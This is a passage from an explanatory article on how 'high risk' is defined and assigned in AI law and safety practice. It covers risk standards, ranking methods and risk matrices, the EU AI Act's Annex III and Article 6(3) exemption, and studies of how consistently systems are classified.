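# What "high risk" means in AI law, product safety and frontier AI development

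## What a risk is and what makes one high

Lawmakers, product regulators and AI companies label AI systems "high risk", usually to decide how much checking a system needs, but they don't share a single definition. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, software that screens job applicants is normally high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. A regulator that puts a diagnostic device in a high-risk class bases that rating on the harm a patient could suffer if the device failed or misled a doctor. When OpenAI rates a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) "High" in a field such as cybersecurity, the company is describing what the model can do, before anyone has worked out how often people will misuse it.

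These labels have different meanings, and none is a measured chance of harm. A tool for screening job applicants can be high-risk under EU law even if it makes fewer mistakes than the recruiters it replaces. "Risk" itself has a standard definition in safety engineering, which the AI Act adopts.

### Probability, severity and what is left over

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international standards guide that engineers know as Guide 51, uses almost the same wording. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Guide 51 as the basis for many international product safety standards.

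Neither document defines "high risk". The 2024 version of Article 3 defined 68 terms, including "systemic risk" but not "high risk". An earlier parliamentary draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" in terms of severity, intensity, probability, duration and the people affected. The final article dropped that definition, although the Act still uses "significant risk" where it exempts some listed systems from the high-risk label.

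Guide 51 takes the idea of risk apart. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The probability of harm then depends on how much exposure there is, on how often something goes wrong, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. Take a program that reads scans and sometimes misses a tumour. The hazard is the missed tumour, and the severity is what late treatment does to the patient. In a hospital where a radiologist rereads every scan, the probability of harm is lower than in one where nobody does, so the same software carries two different risks. (French blurs the distinction: the vocabulary entry IEC's *risk* (2013) warns that "risque" can also mean what English calls a hazard.)

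Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Guide 51 assumes that every product has some, and treats safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, as judged by the values of society at the time. The medical device standard ISO 14971, quoted in *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), similarly describes safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Guide 51 also ranks the safeguards. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, add guards if they cannot, and rely on warnings last, because guards fail and users ignore instructions. By that ranking, a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a model is a guard, because it leaves the hazard in place.

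Guide 51 counts only damage to health, property or the environment as harm. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights. *AI Risk Management*, a May 2026 draft European standard written to support the Act, widens the definition of harm to include interference with those rights, even when the person suffers no material loss. If a program rejects an applicant because of her age, the draft counts that as harm, but Guide 51 does not.

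Many companies use a different definition of risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The notes to that definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways quotes in its entry *Risk*, add that the effect can be positive, negative or both. For a firm that buys a tool to screen job applicants, risk then includes lawsuits and bad publicity, and also the chance that the tool finds better staff than expected. Under this definition, harm to rejected applicants matters mainly because they might sue. A company could therefore follow ISO 31000 carefully and report a low risk for a system that wrongs thousands of people. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, sees fundamental differences between managing risks to an organisation's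 objectives and addressing the risks that AI poses to individuals.

### Five senses of the word, and the trouble with uncertainty

Outside the standards, "risk" is used more loosely. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five technical senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). The word can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer is a risk for smokers) or the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), which is close to what Guide 51 calls a hazard. It can also mean the event's probability, or its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity such as the number of deaths. In decision theory, a decision is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known.

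Two people can agree on how likely a disaster is and how many people it would kill, and still disagree about whether the risk is high, because "risk" can mean the probability of harm or the dangerous thing itself. If a disaster is very unlikely but would kill a million people, someone using the first meaning will call the risk low, and someone using the second will call it high.

Hansson adds that, strictly speaking, probabilities are known only in textbook cases such as fair dice. Everywhere else, treating a decision as one under risk is a simplification, which is reasonable for a component with a long failure record but much less so for a new one. AI systems include both kinds of case. An auditor can estimate a screening tool's error rate from a sample of its decisions. For rare disasters, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that historical data are sparse or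 absent, that assessors may have to ask experts for estimates, and that the limits of this method for frontier AI remain underexplored. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, with incalculable probabilities and impacts, more than they present risks. That may well be right about the worst cases, but regulators and companies still have to decide whether to allow such systems, and they usually assume some probability in doing so, even if they don't state it.

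### Two systems and three ways to rank them

In an invented example, a hiring program called Tool A screens 1,000,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them, causing 10,000 harms a year, none of them fatal. A general-purpose model called Model B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills 1,000,000 people, a figure far more precise than anyone could honestly give. Which is the higher risk?

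The most familiar method is to multiply and add. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write expected risk as a sum over all possible harmful events E, where P is the probability of an event and s its severity:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Let r be the badness of one wrongful rejection and d the badness of one death. Tool A scores 1,000,000 × 0.01 × r, or 10,000r. Model B scores 0.00001 × 1,000,000 × d, or 10d. B outranks A only if 10d is greater than 10,000r, meaning that one death is worse than 1,000 wrongful rejections. Many people will think it obviously is, but someone thinking of the long unemployment and ill health that can follow a lost job may be less sure. We cannot settle the question by arithmetic, because r and d are assumptions, and harms to rights are hard to measure.

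Model B's ten expected deaths a year are an average, because in 99,999 years out of 100,000 it kills nobody and in the remaining one it kills a million people. An extreme harm with a low enough probability can therefore be rated a minimal risk, which Gasiola and colleagues call the blind spot of expected risk. Hansson objects on moral grounds that the rule of minimising expected deaths leaves no room for someone to give extra weight to avoiding large disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies gives 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die gives 0.0005, so the rule requires choosing the second. A regulator who applies the rule to many separate hazards will keep total deaths lowest on average, but this defence is weaker for a catastrophe so large that there may be no later decisions to average over.

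A severity-first rule starts with how bad the harm would be. In the version Gasiola and colleagues describe, a regulator rates severity, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for the systems above it. If the rule is used simply to rank systems by severity, Model B always comes first, because a million deaths are worse than any number of wrongful rejections Tool A could produce in a year. The obvious objection is that Model B would still come first if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100 billion.

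If probability is compared first instead, Tool A always ranks higher, because wrongful rejections are practically certain every year and Tool B's catastrophe is very unlikely. Tool A would rank higher even if its only harm were a late reply to each applicant.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity before probability. It bans some practices, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions), regardless of how probable the harm is. It lists uses with severe effects as high-risk, and probability becomes relevant afterwards, when a provider argues that its own system poses no significant risk. This is an inference from the law's structure. Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines set out a method for calculating risk.

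To apply any of these rules, someone has to choose which event's probability to use. Tool A has a 1% chance of wronging a given applicant, but is almost certain to wrong at least one this year. Model B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and about a 1 in 1,000 chance over a century. Any one of the world's eight billion people has about a 1 in 800 million chance of dying in that catastrophe this year. A company that wants a low rating can pick whichever figure suits it, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". They also warn about giving an event a probability of zero until someone has observed it, which rewards a company for collecting less data. Model B has a better than 99.9% chance of running for fifty years without a catastrophe, so this practice would very likely put its risk at zero for all that time.

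### How a risk matrix arrives at "high"

Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood band and a severity band into a rating. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. A small invented one might look like this:

| Likelihood in a year | No deaths | 1 to 100 deaths | More than 100 deaths |
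|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | High | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | Low | Low | Medium |

Tool A is in the top left cell and Model B is in the bottom right. Both are rated medium, however a reader weighs a death against a lost job. Device C, which has a 1 in 5 chance each year of killing one person, is rated high. But C's expected toll is 0.2 deaths a year and B's is 10, so the matrix ranks C above a system that kills fifty times as many people on average.

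*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors follow from the mathematics of the method. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can give identical ratings to very different risks, and higher ratings to smaller ones. Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance would. A and B fit that pattern, and any scheme that puts everyday errors and catastrophes in one table is prone to the same problem.

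Cox also found that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Suppose one assessor estimates that among 10,000 people wrongly refused work, a few will die earlier because of it. She moves Tool A one column to the right, and its rating becomes high. A colleague who counts only direct effects leaves it at medium.

Numerical scores can hide the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and observability, with easily detected hazards scoring lower. If each rating runs from 1 to 4, as the top score suggests, a catastrophe with the lowest likelihood rating can score at most 16, however many people it would kill.

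*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice for Tool A, because its errors can be counted. For Model B, the numbers would still come from judgement. Assessors currently assign likelihood scores from the available evidence, expert opinion and experience, without a statistical likelihood function, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). A range would at least show how uncertain the estimate is. For Model B, a probability between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year means between 1 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, a spread that the word "rare" hides.

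No method sets the threshold above which a risk counts as high. Whoever draws up a risk matrix chooses which cells to label "high". The draft European standard requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) stresses that no international standard, and none of the coming European ones, determines whether a system is high-risk under Article 6, the Act's classification rule. A system can therefore correctly be classified as high-risk in law and rated "low" in its maker's own matrix.

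### Five questions to ask of the label

Fry, drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, lists five tasks that any risk-based regulator must do: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, assign it to a category, and link that category to institutions and resources. A reader who sees the phrase "high risk" can ask how each of these tasks was done.

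1. What does the rating apply to? It may be a use, a product, a single decision about a person, a model's abilities or a possible future event.
2. Whose harm counts? Under ISO 31000 it may be the company's own. Guide 51 has in mind people, property and the environment, and the AI Act adds fundamental rights.
3. Does the rating come before or after safeguards? A dangerous ability behind a reliable guard can be high on the first reckoning and low on the second.
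4. Who does the rating? A legislature that lists uses in advance has different information, and different incentives, from a company grading its own product.
5. What does the label trigger? It can bring paperwork, an outside inspection, a delayed release or a right to an explanation. Sometimes, as when a researcher warns the public of a high risk, it has no legal effect at all.

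## High risk as a listed use: the EU AI Act's tiers

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The provider checks the use it intends against a list in Annex III, and if that use is listed, the system is normally high-risk. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A separate rule, Article 6(1), covers regulated products such as medical devices.

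### Four tiers, or three and a duty to disclose

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting a long set of requirements. Article 50 adds disclosure duties. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image generators must mark their output as artificial. The Act imposes almost no duties on anything else.

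The European Commission's introductory web page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The same technology can be banned, high-risk or neither, depending on its use. The Act bans employers from using software that reads workers' emotions from their faces, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related, in which case the software is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example from border control. A gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the gate also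 searches for her face in a criminal database, it counts as remote biometric identification, which is on the list.

Official sources use different names for the level of AI systems subject only to disclosure requirements. The Commission's web page describes four levels of risk and calls the third "limited risk". European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) uses a similar pyramid but labels that level "transparency risks" and the bottom level "not regulated".

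Parliament's label for the third level fits the law better. A disclosure duty under Article 50 can apply to a system that is also high-risk. For example, a lawful emotion recognition system is on the Annex III list, and its user must still tell people that it is running. The duty also does not depend on anyone finding that the risk is limited. A voice-cloning program popular with fraudsters has to mark its output in the same way as one used for birthday greetings. The Act's preamble does mention "limited risks" in Recital 53, but there the phrase refers to listed systems that do trivial clerical work. The four-level pyramid is still a fair guide to how heavy the duties are, and the Commission probably intends it only for that purpose.

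Some rules apply even to systems described as "not regulated". Article 4 requires every provider and deployer (an organisation that uses a system in its own work) to support its staff's understanding of AI, and data protection law still applies. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk.

### From risky sectors to a list of uses

The Commission first set out a test for high-risk AI in its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of February 2020. To count as high-risk, an application had to be used in a sector where significant risks could be expected, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and in a way that was likely to cause them. A program that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but normally fail the second. The Commission also proposed treating some uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk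 in any sector.

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission moved from sectors to specific uses, which it listed by area in an annex. Recruitment was now one of the listed uses. The list made the label more predictable, because a company could look up its product without arguing about which risks are "significant". But it also covered software that does something trivial within a listed use, and the proposal had no exemption for such software. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations.

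### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. They fall into eight areas:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive traits |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding on admissions, evaluating students' work, detecting forbidden behaviour by students |
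| Employment | Recruitment, promotion and dismissal, monitoring of workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance pricing, emergency dispatch |
| Law enforcement | Polygraphs, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Help in examining asylum and visa applications, risk assessment of people who want to enter |
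| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing the outcome of elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is listed. In employment, the list leaves out programs that flag discriminatory wording in job adverts and programs that monitor an employer's reputation online. Many entries also apply only to systems that evaluate people. The entry on credit scoring, for example, covers software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores a company's from its balance sheet.

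Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on who uses it and whether they have power over the prospects of the person affected. If a jobseeker uses a program to rank vacancies by how well they suit her, the European Commission considers it outside the list of high-risk uses, because she controls it and the employer has no part in it. If an employment agency uses a program to suggest vacancies to her, the Commission considers it high-risk because it affects which jobs she sees, even though the two programs could produce identical rankings.

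A system stays on the list even if a human makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider can hardly use it to show that its system is not high-risk.

### The way out in Article 6(3)

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter". The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

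- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

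Article 6(3) begins by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues see this as the point where probability becomes relevant, but the European Commission's draft guidelines leave very little room for arguing about it. The Commission writes that providers must interpret the article's four conditions narrowly, and that there is no separate assessment of significant risk beyond checking them. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants therefore cannot escape the high-risk label by proving that it treats fewer people unfairly than human recruiters do. A system that meets one of the conditions may be exempt even if some risk remains. In effect, the test uses how much a system's output influences a decision as a proxy for the size of the risk.

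A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the four conditions it meets. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, performance at work or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but using such data to predict who will be a reliable employee is. The exception applies only to systems already on the list, so a music service does not become high-risk by profiling its listeners.

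Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). Before putting the system on the market, a provider must document its intended purpose, why it is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register it in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both duties and left Article 6(3) unchanged, but shortened the registration form by two items. National authorities can ask for the assessment and disagree with it. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the requirements, they can fine the provider.

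### One recruitment tool in three versions

Imagine a small company that sells recruiters a program in three versions, which rename files, check scores and rank applicants.

The renaming version replaces the file names of incoming applications, such as "scan0042", with the applicant's surname and a job number. If it only follows fixed rules written by a programmer, it is probably not an AI system as the Act defines one, and the Act does not apply. If it uses a trained model to find the surname on a scanned page, it should qualify as either preparatory work or a narrow procedural task. The European Commission does not discuss renaming, but it accepts that converting job applications to another file format can be preparatory work, and that changing a document's metadata can be a narrow procedural task. The program would no longer qualify if it added "strong" or "weak" to the file name, because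 it would then be assessing the applicant.

The company would be wise to register the file renamer in the EU database. The Commission discusses a program that schedules interviews and one that sends personalised emails to acknowledge applications, and it treats both as listed systems that qualify for the exemption. The company could argue that renaming files has nothing to do with the substance of recruitment, so that the renamer was never on the list and needs no exemption, but the Commission's examples count against this.

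The checking version runs after a recruiter has scored all the applicants. It is exempt if it improves the finished work by catching arithmetic errors or scores that contradict the recruiter's own notes. It may also compare the scores with earlier decisions and flag any that look out of line, provided the recruiter has finished, the program gives information about the discrepancy, and a person then reviews the case properly. The exemption doesn't cover a program that works out its own criteria from past decisions and proposes a new score.

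Profiling is the main way the checking version could lose the exemption. A checker evaluates, and so profiles, an applicant when it estimates what they should have scored, or a recruiter when it reports that they are harsh on older candidates. The Commission exempts a program that audits past hiring decisions using anonymised data, but not one that looks for unusual decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. This distinction may be hard to maintain. Recital 53's model case for the exemption is a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading, and it is difficult to see how anyone could describe one teacher's grading pattern without evaluating how that teacher works.

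The ranking version, which puts applicants in order and shows the recruiter the top five, is high-risk, and none of the four conditions applies. The Commission gives a nearly identical example of a matching tool whose rankings recruiters can override but still use as the main input to their decision. The ranking version also evaluates people from their personal data, so the rule on profiling would rule out an exemption even if one of the conditions applied. Tool A, the invented hiring program, is also high-risk.

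If the company combined the three versions in one product, and the parts together materially influenced decisions about applicants, the Commission would assess them as a single system. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together through linked actions. A component such as the renaming or the checking can keep its exemption only if it is separable and its output doesn't feed into the decision.

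### Intended purpose, and systems that can do almost anything

Everything so far depends on a system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, marketing, public statements and technical documents. The provider classifies the system before selling it, so classification doesn't require anyone to have used it. Misuse is outside the intended purpose by definition, even when it is easy to foresee.

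This works well enough for a program with one job. A general-purpose assistant can both write a wedding speech and rank job applicants, and its provider may never have mentioned either use. In its draft guidelines (general principles, paragraph 12), the European Commission says that if the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or rule out high-risk uses, it would deem the system's intended purpose to include those uses. The system is then high-risk, in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its capabilities.

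A disclaimer alone does not keep a system from being classed as high-risk. Suppose a company's terms of service forbid using its assistant for hiring, but its website features a personnel manager who shortlists candidates with it. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is high-risk. To avoid that classification, the company would have to state the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

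If the company does that, it can stay out of the high-risk class even if an employer turns the assistant into a ranking tool. The employer then takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the intended purpose. Normally the original provider must help the new one with documents and technical access. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removes that duty if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

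The Act seems to support what paragraph 12 says about disclaimers. Article 3(12) includes marketing and public statements in the definition of "intended purpose", so a provider's advertising can count against its terms of service. The Act less clearly supports treating silence as intention, because the definition refers to uses that the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions hiring has not specified it. The legislators also wrote foreseeability into the new ban on sexual material, which covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly generate it and lack reasonable safeguards, even if the provider intended something else. Annex III instead mostly refers to systems "intended to be used" for a purpose.

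The practical argument for the Commission's reading is that providers of the most widely useful systems could otherwise avoid the high-risk label by saying as little as possible about their uses. But this reading would also make many ordinary assistants high-risk because of uses that most of their customers will never try. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, concludes that the draft significantly broadens the practical scope of the high-risk rules, and paragraph 12 is a good reason to agree.

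The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reported that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described it as a draft on 30 July, although the Commission had by then adopted final guidelines on transparency. No final version of the high-risk guidelines seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so paragraph 12 could still change.

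### What the label requires and what it permits

The main requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers and human oversight. Article 15 adds accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The company with the ranking tool must therefore find out how the tool could harm applicants, reduce those risks, check its training data for bias, and record what the tool does. It must also tell employers about the tool's limits and design it so that a recruiter can overrule it. Article 9 requires the provider to estimate and evaluate risks, so probability matters at this stage, although it played no part in putting the tool on the list.

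To look for bias, the company may need data about applicants that data protection law normally bars it from using, such as their ethnic origin. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose, under strict conditions and only if other data would not be enough. In 2026 the European Union extended that permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. Providers do this themselves for most systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment tools, and outside bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. Providers that follow official European standards will be legally presumed to comply, but few such standards exist so far. According to European Parliament Research, the first one for high-risk systems,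 on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

A high-risk system that meets the requirements may be sold throughout the EU, and the European Commission states that the classification does not prohibit a system's use. A buyer who takes the label as a warning and picks an unlabelled product may end up with one that was tested less thoroughly. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee that a system is legal, since a recruitment tool that passes every check under the Act can still break discrimination or data protection law. Deployers also have duties, which for some include a fundamental rights impact assessment, and people subject to certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

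### Changing the list

Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new Act. A new use must be in one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the systems already on the list. The Commission can also remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It reviews the list every year.

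The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months. The Commission can use the same method to add to or modify the four conditions in Article 6(3). It cannot create a ninth area, so only the Parliament and the Council could add a dangerous use of AI that falls outside the existing eight, by amending the Act.

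### When the rules begin to apply

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. But the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow, and national authorities were slow to set themselves up. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, therefore moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

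The postponement covers all of Article 6 except the paragraph on guidelines, so anyone who calls a recruitment tool high-risk in December 2026 is, strictly speaking, predicting its status a year later.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, having one unit on the market before that date is enough. If the company sells a single copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, much will depend on what counts as a significant change, since many companies update their AI systems every few weeks.

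## Whether the EU list sorts AI systems by their danger

The most direct test of the EU's list would compare the harm caused by listed and unlisted systems. Researchers have mostly asked easier questions, namely how many AI systems the high-risk label covers and whether different people give the same system the same label. The answers still bear on danger, because a label that depends on who applies it can't reliably show how dangerous a system is.

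### How many systems the label covers

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The share matters because compliance is expensive. A study done for the assessment estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

Two studies found larger shares, but they applied draft versions of the Act, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, assessed 106 systems from a public library of examples, covering ten business functions such as purchasing and marketing. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, thought that one system might be banned, and could not decide about the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore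 have been anything from 18% to 58%. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023) found that the Commission's 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of the German AI systems it examined.

The appliedAI assessors were unsure much more often about some business functions than others. They rated nine of the ten human resources systems high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems low-risk, but could not classify seven of the ten in accounting and finance. For example, they did not know whether a company is enforcing the law on behalf of a public authority when it looks for money laundering because the law requires it to.

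The largest study of the final Act so far appears to be the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). It covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of AI that the Institute identified from public websites. The Institute classified each use by a vote of five language models, and human reviewers checked the results. The reviewers could not classify 69 of the startups. Of the other 559, none had a banned use, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, 26.3% had disclosure duties but no high-risk use, and 48.3% had neither.

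The Institute concludes that the high-risk share among startups is well above the Commission's estimate, but its study does not show that the Commission was wrong. The Commission estimated a share of applications, whereas the Institute counted companies and classed each by its riskiest use. The startups averaged nearly four uses each. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all the uses would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The Institute also ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower the count further. The study is still good evidence that many startups will have to deal with the high-risk rules.

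The 69 unclassified startups show how much a system's classification depends on information that a product description may omit. One sold software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, and this software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. The Institute also describes a program for planning work shifts that may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but can easily become high-risk if it relies on the characteristics of employees. In that case, the change of class seems to reflect a real change in the potential harm to workers.

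### Whether people and models give the same answer

In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study, the models' vote matched the final human label for 89.6% of the classified startups. The reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, so this figure doesn't measure how often two lawyers working separately would agree. The reviewers moved 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it. Without these changes, the high-risk share would have been 35%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may have been too cautious, and newer ones may do better. Or the reviewers may not have looked hard for reasons to disagree when they saw "low-risk".

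Models also do fairly well on invented cases. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language-model system on short scenarios that stated the user's role, the field, the input data and the intended use. The system scored 0.85 for high-risk cases and 0.87 for banned ones on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. It had more trouble separating "limited" from "minimal" risk, perhaps partly because the answer key defines limited-risk systems as ones in or near critical fields, although the Act's disclosure duties don't depend on those fields. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), another test of AI systems on the Act, an answer that mentions "limited risk" must add that the term has no legal definition, so an assistant could satisfy one test and lose marks on the other.

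The results are much worse for real incidents. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected news reports of harm involving AI and had experts assign 2,285 incidents to one of four risk levels. Two experts labelled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. These experts, too, started from labels that a model had suggested. Across all the labels, which also covered causes and types of harm, their agreement was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five model set-ups, tested on incidents set aside for that purpose, matched the experts' risk level only 50% to 54% of the time, but got the timing of the harm (before or after deployment) right more than 90% of the time.

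One would expect this gap between invented scenarios and news reports, because the law classifies systems by intended purpose. It is often impossible to work out a system's legal class only from how it hurt people. The scenarios state the purpose, but a news story about a harmful chatbot usually describes what happened and may never mention the purpose given in the provider's documents.

Many company staff find classification hard even though they know what their own systems are for. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave an online questionnaire based on the Act to 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. They watched the first 11 use it and let the other 67 complete it alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment.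 In the observed group, several people answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, and often misclassified it as a result. They were considering danger, but most of the Act's classification rules depend on purpose. The study measured difficulty rather than accuracy, so we don't know how many of the 67 got the right answer.

### The harms that reach the news

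Zhang and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about danger. They grouped about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 incidents and used a model to label the type of harm. The most common type was lack of capability or robustness, at about 20%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm made up 18%, fraud and manipulation 12%, and false or misleading information 11%.

Much of the harm that journalists report comes from AI systems outside the high-risk class, because most entries on the EU list concern institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, such as employers, banks and the police. If a criminal clones a voice to steal from a pensioner, the tool is probably not on the list, and its provider never intended that use.

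The figures suggest that the absence of a high-risk label is weak evidence of safety, especially for general tools that criminals can misuse. They are not enough to conclude that the list names the wrong uses, because news reports overrepresent dramatic events, and an applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never find out, let alone tell a journalist. The model's labels are also unreliable for individual incidents.

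### Gasiola, Cen and Zufall on measuring harm to rights

Checking whether the list sorts AI systems by danger requires a way to measure danger, and the AI Act makes this difficult. Its definition of risk implies that risk can be calculated, but the Act also protects rights such as privacy and dignity, which have no natural unit. Gasiola and colleagues note that some legal scholars doubt anyone can measure the value of a fundamental right. The Commission said in 2021 that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

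Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already do something similar. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Courts also decide which of two conflicting rights should prevail, and over many cases these decisions produce a ranking of harms. The €400 award seems weak support, since paying compensation for a wrong doesn't make it permissible. The ranking is more promising, but it can't be multiplied by a probability. It may show that losing a job is worse than losing an afternoon, but not whether a 1% chance of losing the job is worse than a 50% chance of losing the afternoon.

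Their own account of the Act has two steps:

1. Weigh the possible harm to people's rights, health and safety against the purpose of the system. The result is the risk that the system would pose without regulation.
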